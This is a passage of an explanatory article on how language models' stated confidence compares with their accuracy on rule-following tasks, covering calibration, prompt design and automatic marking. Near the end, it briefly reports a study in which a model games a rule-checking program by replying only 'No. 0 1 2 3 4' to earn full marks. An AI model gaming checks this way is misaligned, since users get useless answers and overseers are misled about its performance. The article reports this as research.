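# Stated confidence and accuracy in large language models on rule-following tasks

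## Stated confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

When asked how sure they are of an answer, large language models usually give a percentage, called their stated confidence. This percentage is useful only if it bears some relation to accuracy, the share of the model's answers that are correct. The two often differ, and confidence is usually higher than accuracy, an excess researchers call overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found an average of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Tasks with an explicit rule are good for studying overconfidence because they leave little room for dispute over which answers are correct.

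Suppose someone tells a model to write exactly three sentences about the sea without the letter "e". The model writes, "A calm bay lay still at dawn. Gulls sat on a rock and sang. Soon a boat cut across that dark blue bay." The person then asks how likely it is that the text follows the instruction, and the model answers 95%. The text has three sentences, but it fails because "blue" contains an "e".

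A model's mistakes on this task are not very surprising. A text that avoids a particular letter is called a lipogram, and "e" is hard to avoid because it makes up roughly 12% of the letters in ordinary English (Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues, 2025, *Gatsby without the 'E'*). Ernest Vincent Wright tied down the "e" key of his typewriter to write *Gadsby*, a novel of over 50,000 words, and a few e's still got through. The stated confidence of 95% is more surprising, because checking three short sentences for one letter is far easier than writing them, and the text was already complete when the model was asked about its confidence.

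A single failure is weak evidence that a model's stated confidence is too high. A model that is right 95 times in 100 when it states 95% confidence is still wrong five times, and this could be one of the five. The stated confidence is more suspect if the person repeats the request for a hundred different subjects, the model states about 95% each time, and only sixty of the texts obey the rule. Overconfidence, which can only be measured over a set of answers, is then about 35 percentage points.

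### Where the number comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model learns to compute these probabilities in pre-training, where developers have it predict how books, articles, computer code and web discussions continue.

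Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how developers turn such a predictor into a chatbot. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model fills in the Assistant's part. Post-training then makes the replies people want more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on checking whether the answer is correct. Reasoning models are also trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

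The model outputs "95%" because "95" is a probable continuation after a question about confidence. No separate process counts the letters in the reply, and the model doesn't have to reread its text. A reasoning model may check the reply letter by letter in its intermediate steps, and the result can then improve its confidence estimate. Such checks are harder than they look because models process text as tokens, and a model typically receives "blue" as one token rather than four letters. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) reports that language models of that time often failed at tasks that depend on individual letters.

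A model's stated confidence is not arbitrary. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how it forms inside three open models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found that an internal evaluation of the answer forms just after the answer ends, before any request for a rating, and that the model draws on this evaluation when asked for one. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only about 10% of the variation in stated confidence, so it was not simply a readout of those probabilities. But the evaluation was rough, and a randomly chosen right answer from Gemma had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time. The questions came from trivia, mathematics and general-knowledge sets, and whether the same mechanism operates when a model rates its own lipogram is an open question.

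### Three signals that share a name

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three quantities, and knowing one of them is little help in estimating the others. Stated confidence is the easiest to collect, because anyone with access to a chatbot can get it from one reply in ordinary text.

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to each token, or piece of text, in its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, average it over the tokens with a geometric mean, so that long answers do not score lower because of their length. The method requires no extra text from the model, but the evaluator must be able to see the probabilities, and most commercial systems do not expose them. For the text about the sea, it would also measure how natural the wording is rather than whether it follows the rule. "Blue" is a natural word after "dark", so it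 can have a high probability even though it breaks the rule. The figure also depends on the text that comes before the answer. When Kim and Kang held each answer constant and changed only that text, the average token probability went from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

To measure agreement among repeated answers, the evaluator asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts the matching replies. If eight give the same answer, agreement is 0.8. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this method, like stated confidence, needs only the model's text, but multiplies the computation by the number of repetitions. It suits a logic puzzle whose answer is a single letter. It is of little use when the model must write about the sea under a spelling rule, because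 ten requests produce ten different texts, and comparing their meanings doesn't show whether the spelling follows the rule.

Agreement can also mislead because a model can make the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and drew three further answers to each question. All three further answers repeated the original error in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence did much better on the same questions, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 96% of the time for one model and 94% for the other, compared with 77% and 79% for agreement.

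That result is a reason not to dismiss stated confidence altogether, but it comes from 100 trivia questions. Results on harder questions differ. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement and stated confidence with the probability the model gives to the token "True" when it has to mark its own answer true or false. It tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and 50 competition mathematics problems. None of the signals was reliable enough on its own to decide when the model should decline to answer. The model returned a usable confidence number for only three of the 50 mathematics problems.

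### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence signal needs both calibration and discrimination, and weather forecasts show how the two differ. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast. But the forecasts don't help residents tell wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster announces 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry day. These forecasts are poorly calibrated, since they average 83% in a town where it rains 30% of the time. They still have perfect discrimination, because a resident who notices the pattern can tell which days will be wet.

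A language model can state the probability that its answer is right, much as a forecaster states the probability of rain. If the model is well calibrated, then nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, for example, are correct. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy, so it is a measure of calibration and does not measure discrimination.

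One of these faults is easier to fix than the other. Past records are enough to translate the colleague's 90% into "rain" and 80% into "dry", but no translation can help when a forecaster always gives the same number. Stated confidence tends towards this second problem, because so much of it is near the top of the scale. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models of the Qwen2.5 family for a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also collected ratings in words, such as "certain" or "mostly guessing", and adjusted them to fit the accuracy observed on earlier questions. The adjusted ratings looked well calibrated, largely because they stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much like the forecast of 30% every day. Agreement among ten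 repeated answers was worse calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well.

Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on how the stated confidence is used. Someone who treats "95%" as the odds and bets on it needs calibration. A company that sends the tenth of its cases with the lowest stated confidence to a human reviewer needs only discrimination.

### Tasks with a rule

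In a rule-following task, an explicit, checkable rule determines whether an answer is right or wrong. This avoids a problem in other tests of confidence, where an error in the answer key can make a model look overconfident when it was right to be confident. Meyer and colleagues had to audit their trivia questions for such errors before they could score the signals. A short program can often mark answers to a rule-following task. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of a 400-word limit, which a word counter can check.

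Marking programs check only the finished text, so they can't establish whether a model obeyed an instruction such as "read each file individually", which leaves no trace in the reply. They may also enforce a rule's wording but not its purpose. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* used human raters alongside the automatic check for banned vowels, to catch replies that switched to a foreign language or swapped in Cyrillic characters that look like the forbidden letter. Programs also make mistakes. When Ghosh and colleagues had people review 200 automatic marks, five were wrong, and in each case the program had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting.

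Instructions about form, such as a ban on the letter "e", are the simplest rule-following tasks. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, uses 36 types of them, each with its own checking program. One sample prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy with no "e", in exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" included. Given eight instructions at once, the 15 models tested followed any given instruction about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. Stated confidence can therefore be meaningfully compared with accuracy only if the question about confidence specifies whether it concerns one instruction or the whole reply.

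Other tasks supply the rules and ask for a judgement on a case. For example, a question might give the rule, common in card games, that players must follow the suit led if they can, and ask whether a player holding two hearts and a spade may play the spade when hearts are led. The answer is no, and the question contains everything needed to work it out. Michael and colleagues included a harder version, the analytical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These describe a situation and its conditions and offer five answers. Marking only requires comparing the model's choice with the answer key.

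In a third group of tasks, the model must work out a hidden rule. For example, the evaluator says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the rule, and the model then proposes other triples, learns whether each one fits, and tries to guess the rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses this game. Code checks the triples, but a second language model judges whether a guess in words is equivalent to the hidden rule, so the marking is less reliable than a letter count. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) replaces the numbers with categories of things and allows up to 20 turns. A language model also judges whether each proposal fits, so the model being tested may receive false feedback.

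The sensible level of confidence differs across these tasks. Once a lipogram is written, a careful check removes all doubt, so the ideal confidence is close to 0% or 100%. The same is true of the spade. When the rule is hidden, some doubt is reasonable because the evidence may fit several rules. If 8, 10, 12 also passes, the rule could be "even numbers that rise by two" or "any rising numbers", and 95% confidence in either would be premature, even if the guess later proved correct.

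### How a high number can accompany a wrong answer

A model can break a rule 40% of the time and still state 95% confidence in every reply, because the answer and the stated confidence are separate outputs. A program that attached "95%" to every reply would state the same confidence whether the replies were all right or all wrong. Language models are less crude than that, but no step in generating a reply compares the stated confidence with an assessment of whether the answer is correct.

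Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a separation between accuracy and stated confidence inside three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They fitted one direction in each model's internal activity that tracked how often it answered a question correctly, and another that tracked the confidence it stated. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no overlap). This result is in tension with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that stated confidence draws on a real evaluation of the answer, but both can be true, because an evaluation may determine the stated number and still be a poor guide to accuracy. The studies also used different models and prompts, so it is uncertain how far the two signals diverge in a current commercial chatbot.

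Training can bring a model's stated confidence in line with its accuracy if developers reward confidence that matches its results. Rewarding only correct answers may raise accuracy without changing stated confidence. Someone using a finished model has to measure the gap instead, by checking a few hundred answers and counting how many of those given at 95% confidence were correct. If 60% were correct, the user can read "95%" from that model on that task as 60%, but a different kind of rule requires a new count.

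## How to ask a model for its confidence

An evaluator can get a stated confidence by adding one sentence to the prompt, but researchers have no standard sentence for the purpose. For a question about following suit in a card game, the whole prompt could read:

> In this game, players must follow the suit led if they can. Hearts are led, and a player holds two hearts and a spade. May the player play the spade? Write "yes" or "no" on the first line. On the second line, write the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0% to 100%, and nothing else.

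With this prompt, the model states its confidence as a percentage, gives one number for the answer it chose, and gives that number in the same reply as the answer. The answer also appears in the model's own turn of the conversation. Changing any of these four choices can change the number even when the answer stays the same.

### The first experiments

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state probabilities for its answers to 21 kinds of arithmetic question. They labelled each answer in the training examples with GPT-3's own accuracy on that kind of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of a certain kind of subtraction question right, for example, they labelled every answer to those questions 30%, including the correct ones.

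After training on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, the model could state fairly reasonable probabilities on some unfamiliar questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. Its mean squared error on these was 0.220, against 0.341 for a fixed guess, but on multiplication and division it did no better than the fixed guess. Models that state probabilities aren't necessarily overconfident, and when this one misjudged its confidence on the questions with several correct answers, it was underconfident. It had learned its level of confidence from harder questions, since GPT-3's median accuracy was only 21% on the training questions and 65% on those with several correct answers.

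By 2023, chat models would state a probability on request without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five of them on short factual questions and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer. Several of the models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated this probability from agreement among ten repeated answers.

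The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 as expected calibration error (ECE), which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is ideal. TriviaQA has trivia questions, SciQ has science exam questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception.

| How the researchers obtained the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
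| Agreement among ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess, number in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, number in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, numbers in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Four guesses, numbers in a second reply | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| One guess, confidence in words | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) reported less favourable results. It tested five models on arithmetic, counting, dates, law and other subjects. Most of the stated confidence levels were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but accuracy was often far lower. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4 gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

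The two findings are compatible. Tian and colleagues showed that stated confidence was closer to accuracy than agreement was, but it could still be much too high. An ECE of 0.389 on TruthfulQA is better than 0.451 but still poor. The tasks also differed. A model that always states 90% confidence looks well calibrated on trivia it gets right nine times in ten, but badly overconfident on arithmetic it gets right half the time. When Xiong and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step through school mathematics problems, it was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence couldn't help identify the wrong answers because it was the same for all of them.

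### Percentages, short scales and words

A percentage scale offers 101 values, but models use few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right on 85% of the questions where it did.

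A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than a percentage scale. Dai and Wang measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, adjusting for task difficulty. A score of 1 means the ratings captured all the available information. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on the percentage scale and 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 20. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 0.82 to 0.89, and the other models also improved. A scale from 0 to 10 did about as well as percentages, and 0 to 5 was mostly worse. Nobody has shown that the small gains from the 0–20 scale carry over to rule-following tasks. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared only two ranges, for models that judge answers, and favours 0–100 over 0–1.

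Evaluators sometimes try to lower a model's stated confidence by changing the ends of the scale, but this can backfire. On a scale where 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty, a reply of 90 corresponds to 75%. The models in Dai and Wang's study didn't adjust to such a scale and kept giving replies close to 100, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a deliberately odd scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of one model's replies were clearly outside the range. Most of the numbers were still multiples of five, which suggests that the models were partly repeating familiar round numbers.

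Stating confidence in words avoids false precision, but researchers must convert the words into numbers to compare them with accuracy. Tian and colleagues had models choose from expressions such as "almost certain" and "likely", and took each expression's numerical value from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's ECE was lower with words than with numbers on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but higher on TriviaQA. The conversion matters as much as the words. When the researchers replaced the survey values with the accuracy they had observed for each expression on other questions, GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.241 to 0.082, even though the model's replies were the same.

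Other wording changes mattered less. When Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to answer as a well-calibrated forecaster, its score hardly changed. Reversing the labels at the two ends of the scale lowered the score only slightly.

### One number or one for every option

With a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can ask for the model's confidence in only the option it chose or in every option. Confidence in the chosen option is enough to compute overconfidence, but asking about every option also shows whether the model's confidence depends on the answer at all.

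It is worth checking whether a confidence signal depends on the answer, because one that doesn't can still score well. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. They gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence, based only on how easy the question was. This signal had almost perfect calibration and ranked a right answer above a wrong one 83% of the time, but it couldn't help anyone choose between two conflicting answers to the same question.

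Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open models for their confidence in each of the four options of an exam question, one at a time. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. A model can therefore give one answer high confidence and give the other options nearly as much.

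When an evaluator asks for several guesses in one reply, the model writes down alternatives, and the evaluator uses the confidence stated for the best one. In the table above, GPT-3.5's error on SciQ falls from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they have to consider why they might be wrong. The method suits a logic puzzle with several candidate answers, or a game in which the model must guess a hidden rule. It is less suitable for judging whether a finished text obeys its instruction, because there are only two possible answers.

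An evaluator can ask for one confidence number for the whole reply or one for each instruction. Suppose a prompt contains eight instructions and the model's stated confidence is 95% for each. If failures are independent, the probability that the reply follows all eight is 0.95^8, or about 66%. Xiong and colleagues did the same calculation for reasoning problems, asking for confidence in each step and multiplying the results. Asking about each instruction also shows the evaluator which one has the lowest stated confidence.

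### In the same reply or afterwards

A model can state its confidence in the same reply as its answer, without a second request. It can give the number after the answer, when it has the whole answer in front of it, or before, as a forecast about an attempt it has yet to make. A forecast is useful for deciding whether to let the model try at all.

The evaluator can also ask for confidence in a second message, after the model has answered. In the tests of GPT-3.5, this made calibration worse when the model gave a single guess, raising expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.340. With several guesses, the effect was inconsistent. A second message therefore does not guarantee a more careful estimate, though in these tests the model had to reply with only a number and had no room to check anything.

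Xiong and colleagues got better results from asking for confidence in a separate question when they moved that question into a new conversation. They presented the answer as a "possible answer", told the model to analyse it, and then asked for a number. Of the five prompts they compared, this one gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement over a plain request. But the method changes when the question is asked, how much room the model has to reason, and where the answer appears to come from, so the result doesn't show which of these changes helped.

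Letting a model reason before it answers has a different effect from letting it check its answer afterwards. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning often made answers more accurate while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%, so the gap between the two narrowed. Tian and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably improve calibration on factual questions, where there is less to work out. Both studies predate today's reasoning models, so they are poor evidence of how such a model behaves when it has time to check its work.

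For a rule that the model can check, a separate question with room for checking is the natural choice. After the model has written a text without the letter "e", the evaluator could open a new conversation with this prompt:

> Below are an instruction and a text. Check the text against each part of the instruction. Then write, on a line of its own, the probability from 0% to 100% that the text follows the whole instruction.

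This prompt measures the model's confidence after a check. That confidence may be much lower than what the model states while writing the text, so an evaluator who wants to know what ordinary users see should ask for confidence as the model writes.

### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models favour answers that appear to be their own. They took questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn of a dialogue. They then asked the model for its confidence as a percentage or in words from "very low" to "very high", or measured it as the probability of the token "true".

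Average confidence was higher for the answer in the assistant's turn under all three methods. The difference was 15.8 percentage points with the "true" token, 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with words. It varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 35.4 for the larger Qwen3 model. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in the assistant's answer, by 11.2 points with percentages and 22.2 with words. This is surprising because chat models are known for agreeing with their users, which would favour the user's answer. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is good.

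Two details limit what the experiment can show. The researchers wrote each of the four options into the assistant's turn, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong, and many were answers it would not have chosen. The questions also differed slightly, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The experiment still shows that presentation alone can change the model's stated confidence by a large amount.

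Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing the model its answer as if the user had supplied it. This lowered ECE on average in every task they tried, including school mathematics. It helps by reducing confidence that was too high, so a model whose confidence was already well calibrated or too low could become less well calibrated. A lower average ECE also doesn't show that the model has become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

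Some of the preference may come from the answer itself rather than its label. Kim and Kang gave five open models answers without saying who had written them, and had the models fill in only the probability. When a model had got a question wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the correct one. Across all questions, the models rated the correct answer only 5.6 points higher than a plausible wrong one. Spelling had a larger effect. When the standard form of a trivia answer differed from the first listed alternative, the models rated the standard form 15.2 points higher, although both were right.

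Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the chat format itself makes models overconfident. They compared six base models, which have had only pre-training, with post-trained versions of the same models, and took the probability of the answer's letter as confidence. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the chat format, and 0.22 with it. Most of the increase came from post-training, in which models may learn that confident replies earn higher rewards.

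Stated percentages were much worse throughout. Average ECE was about 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in the chat format. These figures cover all four options, three of them wrong, so they are higher than they would be for the model's chosen answers alone. But they still show that a base model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated percentages.

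### When the comparison changes but the answer doesn't

Researchers often judge a model's stated confidence by comparing it with token probability, and the result depends on how they measure both. Kim and Kang tracked this comparison across 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets, changing only the text before each answer.

Whether token probability or stated confidence performs better can depend on the prompt after which the token probability is read. When the researchers read it after a bare question, token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 57% of the time on average, compared with 70% for stated confidence. When they read it after the prompt that had produced the answer, its figure rose to 76%. The change of prompt also shifted the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between the two signals by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average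 difference of 0.304 after the bare question. In eight of the 20 combinations, the better-calibrated signal changed, and the result was statistically supported under both prompts.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. The request for a probability had little effect on the ranking. Either signal can therefore come out ahead, depending on the prompt, even when a study's calculations are correct, which helps explain why published comparisons disagree. Anyone using token probability to decide whether to accept a model's answer should measure it after the prompt that produced the answer, since that is how it will be used.

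### Overconfident and unreadable replies

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) varied the prompt on a larger scale in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. Their main results on confidence come from five open models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters each. They gave each model 500 questions from each of five sets, in five versions of the prompt, and asked for its confidence in a follow-up message.

The hardest set was MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities for the same answers. On the easier sets, neither stated confidence nor token probability was consistently better calibrated.

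Karmakar and Chatterjee tested whether the wording of the follow-up was responsible for the overconfidence by asking first for a decimal between 0 and 1 and then, in a second run, for a percentage. All five models were overconfident both times, and for four of them the gap between stated confidence and accuracy changed by less than 10 points. For Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 60 points to 32, but only one version of the prompt had enough usable replies in the second run. The finding that these models are overconfident on hard questions is solid, but the exact size of the gap is less certain.

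A stated confidence is usable only if a program can find the number in the reply, and some replies contain none. When Mistral 7B classified sentences as positive or negative, it gave a readable number in only 0.2% of replies with one version of the prompt. The rate was at least 94% with three other versions. The follow-up question was identical each time, and only the wording of the original task changed. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the first version's rate rose to 32%. They also limited each follow-up reply to eight tokens, so a reply that began with a full sentence could have been cut off before the number.

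Kim and Kang had a similar problem when they switched from decimals to percentages. They accepted only replies with the label "Probability:". Llama 3 8B often left it out, so they could use just 26% of its replies. The other four models included the label at least 99% of the time.

A more lenient program finds more numbers but can pick the wrong ones. If it takes the first number in the reply, it may read "All 3 sentences avoid the letter, so I am 95% sure" as a confidence of 3%. On a percentage scale, "0.9" could mean 90% or 0.9%, and "1" could mean 1% or 100%. Evaluators should decide how to handle such cases before they see the results.

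Leaving out replies without a readable confidence number is harmless only if they resemble the rest. If 42% of a model's replies contain a number, and those numbers average 90%, the average confidence over all replies could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. The evaluator should also compute accuracy on the same replies as confidence. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy between replies with a number and replies without one can look like overconfidence.

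### What a report should disclose

A reader can't interpret an average stated confidence without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. A report should therefore include:

- the exact prompts for the answer and for the confidence, including any system prompt or example number;
- the scale, the meaning of its two ends, and the value given to each word if the model answered in words;
- the timing: whether the number came before the answer, after it in the same reply, or in a separate message, and whether the model could reason first;
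- whether the answer appeared in the assistant's turn or the user's, and whether the number refers to one option, one instruction or the whole reply;
- the rule for finding the number, and any limit on the length of the reply;
- the share of unusable replies for each model, task and prompt, because an average across them can hide a near-total failure in one.

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend repeating the measurement with a second prompt that uses a different scale and format. If the gap between stated confidence and accuracy remains, it is less likely to be a product of the prompt. Dai and Wang advise looking at the distribution of the stated confidences before computing anything from them, since a model may average 95% by answering 95 every time.

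A sufficient description for the text without the letter "e" could be this short: "In a new conversation, we showed the model the instruction and its finished text in the user's turn. We let it check the text and asked for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the text followed the whole instruction. We accepted only a number on a line of its own. Of 500 replies, 12 had no such number, and we left those texts out of both averages. The full prompt is in the appendix."

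## How to set rule-following tasks and mark them

To compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, an evaluator has to set tasks and decide which replies count as correct. For instructions about form, evaluators usually follow the example of IFEval, a test that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, built from 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check. It leaves out vague instructions such as "write with a funny tone".

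### Turning a rule into a program

An IFEval task consists of a prompt, a checking program for each instruction in it, and the settings for that program. If the prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words, the program counts the words, and the settings are "at least" and "400". An evaluator can make a new task by changing the number in both the prompt and the settings, without writing any new code. Other instructions need different checks:

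- If the reply must contain no commas, the program searches for a comma and fails the reply if it finds one.
- If the reply must finish with an exact phrase, the program compares the end of the reply with that phrase.
- If the whole reply must be in JSON, a strict format for data, the program tries to read it as JSON and fails it if it can't.

Zhou and colleagues wrote the prompts by adding one to three random instructions to a simple task. They used a language model to find illogical combinations and to vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

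Even simple checks have edge cases. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the reply contains the asterisks that mark bold type and fails an exact comparison, although most readers would accept it. The researchers therefore calculate a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the reply with the asterisks, the first line and the last line removed, in every combination, and accepts the reply if any version passes. This allows for openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also accept a reply that breaks a rule. For example, a reply that exceeds its word limit may pass once the program removes the first line.

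GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts under strict marking and 79.3% under loose marking. Switching from strict to loose marking would therefore lower its measured overconfidence by 2.4 percentage points, even though its replies would be the same.

### Errors in the marking

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected a small number of faulty IFEval tasks. One prompt asked for the "#" character at least four times, but the checking program could count only letters. Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the program was set to require fewer than six. A third told the model to avoid commas and also to repeat a sentence that contained them. A model that obeyed the second prompt and stated 95% confidence would have looked overconfident because the program would have marked its correct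 answer wrong.

Using a language model as the marker avoids some of these problems but can cause larger ones. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) marked the same kind of task with checking programs and with GPT-4o. When prompts contained ten instructions, the programs marked 21.3% of replies as following all ten, while GPT-4o marked 65.7% as doing so. If the tested model's average stated confidence were 90%, its overconfidence would be about 69 percentage points using the programs' marks and 24 using GPT-4o's.

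Model judges can be more accurate than this. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests models on instructions that conflict with their training, compared its judge's marks with marks that human experts had verified. Choosing the best judge for each type of instruction and giving it more detailed marking guidance raised accuracy from 88% to 98%. But there is little reason to use a judge for a rule that a program can check.

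A program that checks only the rule can also pass a useless reply. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, describe a request that the model DeepSeek V4 Pro normally answered with a good explanation. When they added the rule that the reply must include exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program gave this reply full marks, but the average rating from three model judges fell from 9.33 out of 10 to 2.00. Among the leading models they tested, those that followed the rules more often tended to answer requests less well.

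An evaluator should ask for the model's confidence in the five numbers only, because the program marks only those. The question "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" could reasonably be read as covering the explanation too.

### One rule or all of them

When a prompt contains several rules, an evaluator can measure per-rule accuracy, the share of rules the model followed, or whole-reply accuracy, the share of replies that followed every rule. Suppose there are *m* prompts with *n* rules each, and each rule scores 1 if the reply follows it and 0 if not. Per-rule accuracy is the sum of the scores divided by *m* × *n*. To calculate whole-reply accuracy, the evaluator multiplies the scores within each reply, which gives 1 only if every rule scored 1, and averages the products over the *m* prompts.

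Rules with conditions need extra care. If a rule applies only when the reply contains a table, a reply without a table neither follows nor breaks it. *OctoBench* (2026), a test for coding agents, leaves such rules out of both measures.

The gap between the two measures widens quickly as rules are added. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all ten in about 60% of its replies (0.95^10). The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

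| Success on each rule | 3 rules, all followed | 5 rules, all followed | 10 rules, all followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Someone who asks this model how likely "the response" is to be correct may get an answer of 95%, which is exactly right for each rule but 35 points too high for the whole reply. Some measured overconfidence could therefore come from models estimating their success on each rule while evaluators mark the whole reply. This is only an arithmetical possibility, and it doesn't show that models actually do this. An evaluator can remove the ambiguity by asking for "the probability that your reply follows all ten instructions".

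Failures are rarely independent, so whole-reply accuracy has to be measured rather than calculated from the success rate on each rule. With ten rules and 95% success on each, it could range from 50%, if no reply contained more than one failure, to 95%, if all the failures fell in the same replies. In Vasileva's test with eight instructions, independent failures would have left fewer than 0.1% of replies perfect, but the actual share was 5.7%. One reason is that the average covered models of differing ability, and the better ones produced more of the perfect replies.

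The choice between per-rule and whole-reply accuracy matters most when there are many rules. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews IFScale, a test in which the best of 20 models had a per-rule accuracy of 68% when asked to include 500 words in a business report. In another study it reviews, each of five models broke at least one rule in almost every reply once there were 80 rules. Whole-reply accuracy can also be low with only a few rules. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most of the advanced models tested met all the requirements less than half the time on coding tasks with three or more requirements.

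### Once or every time

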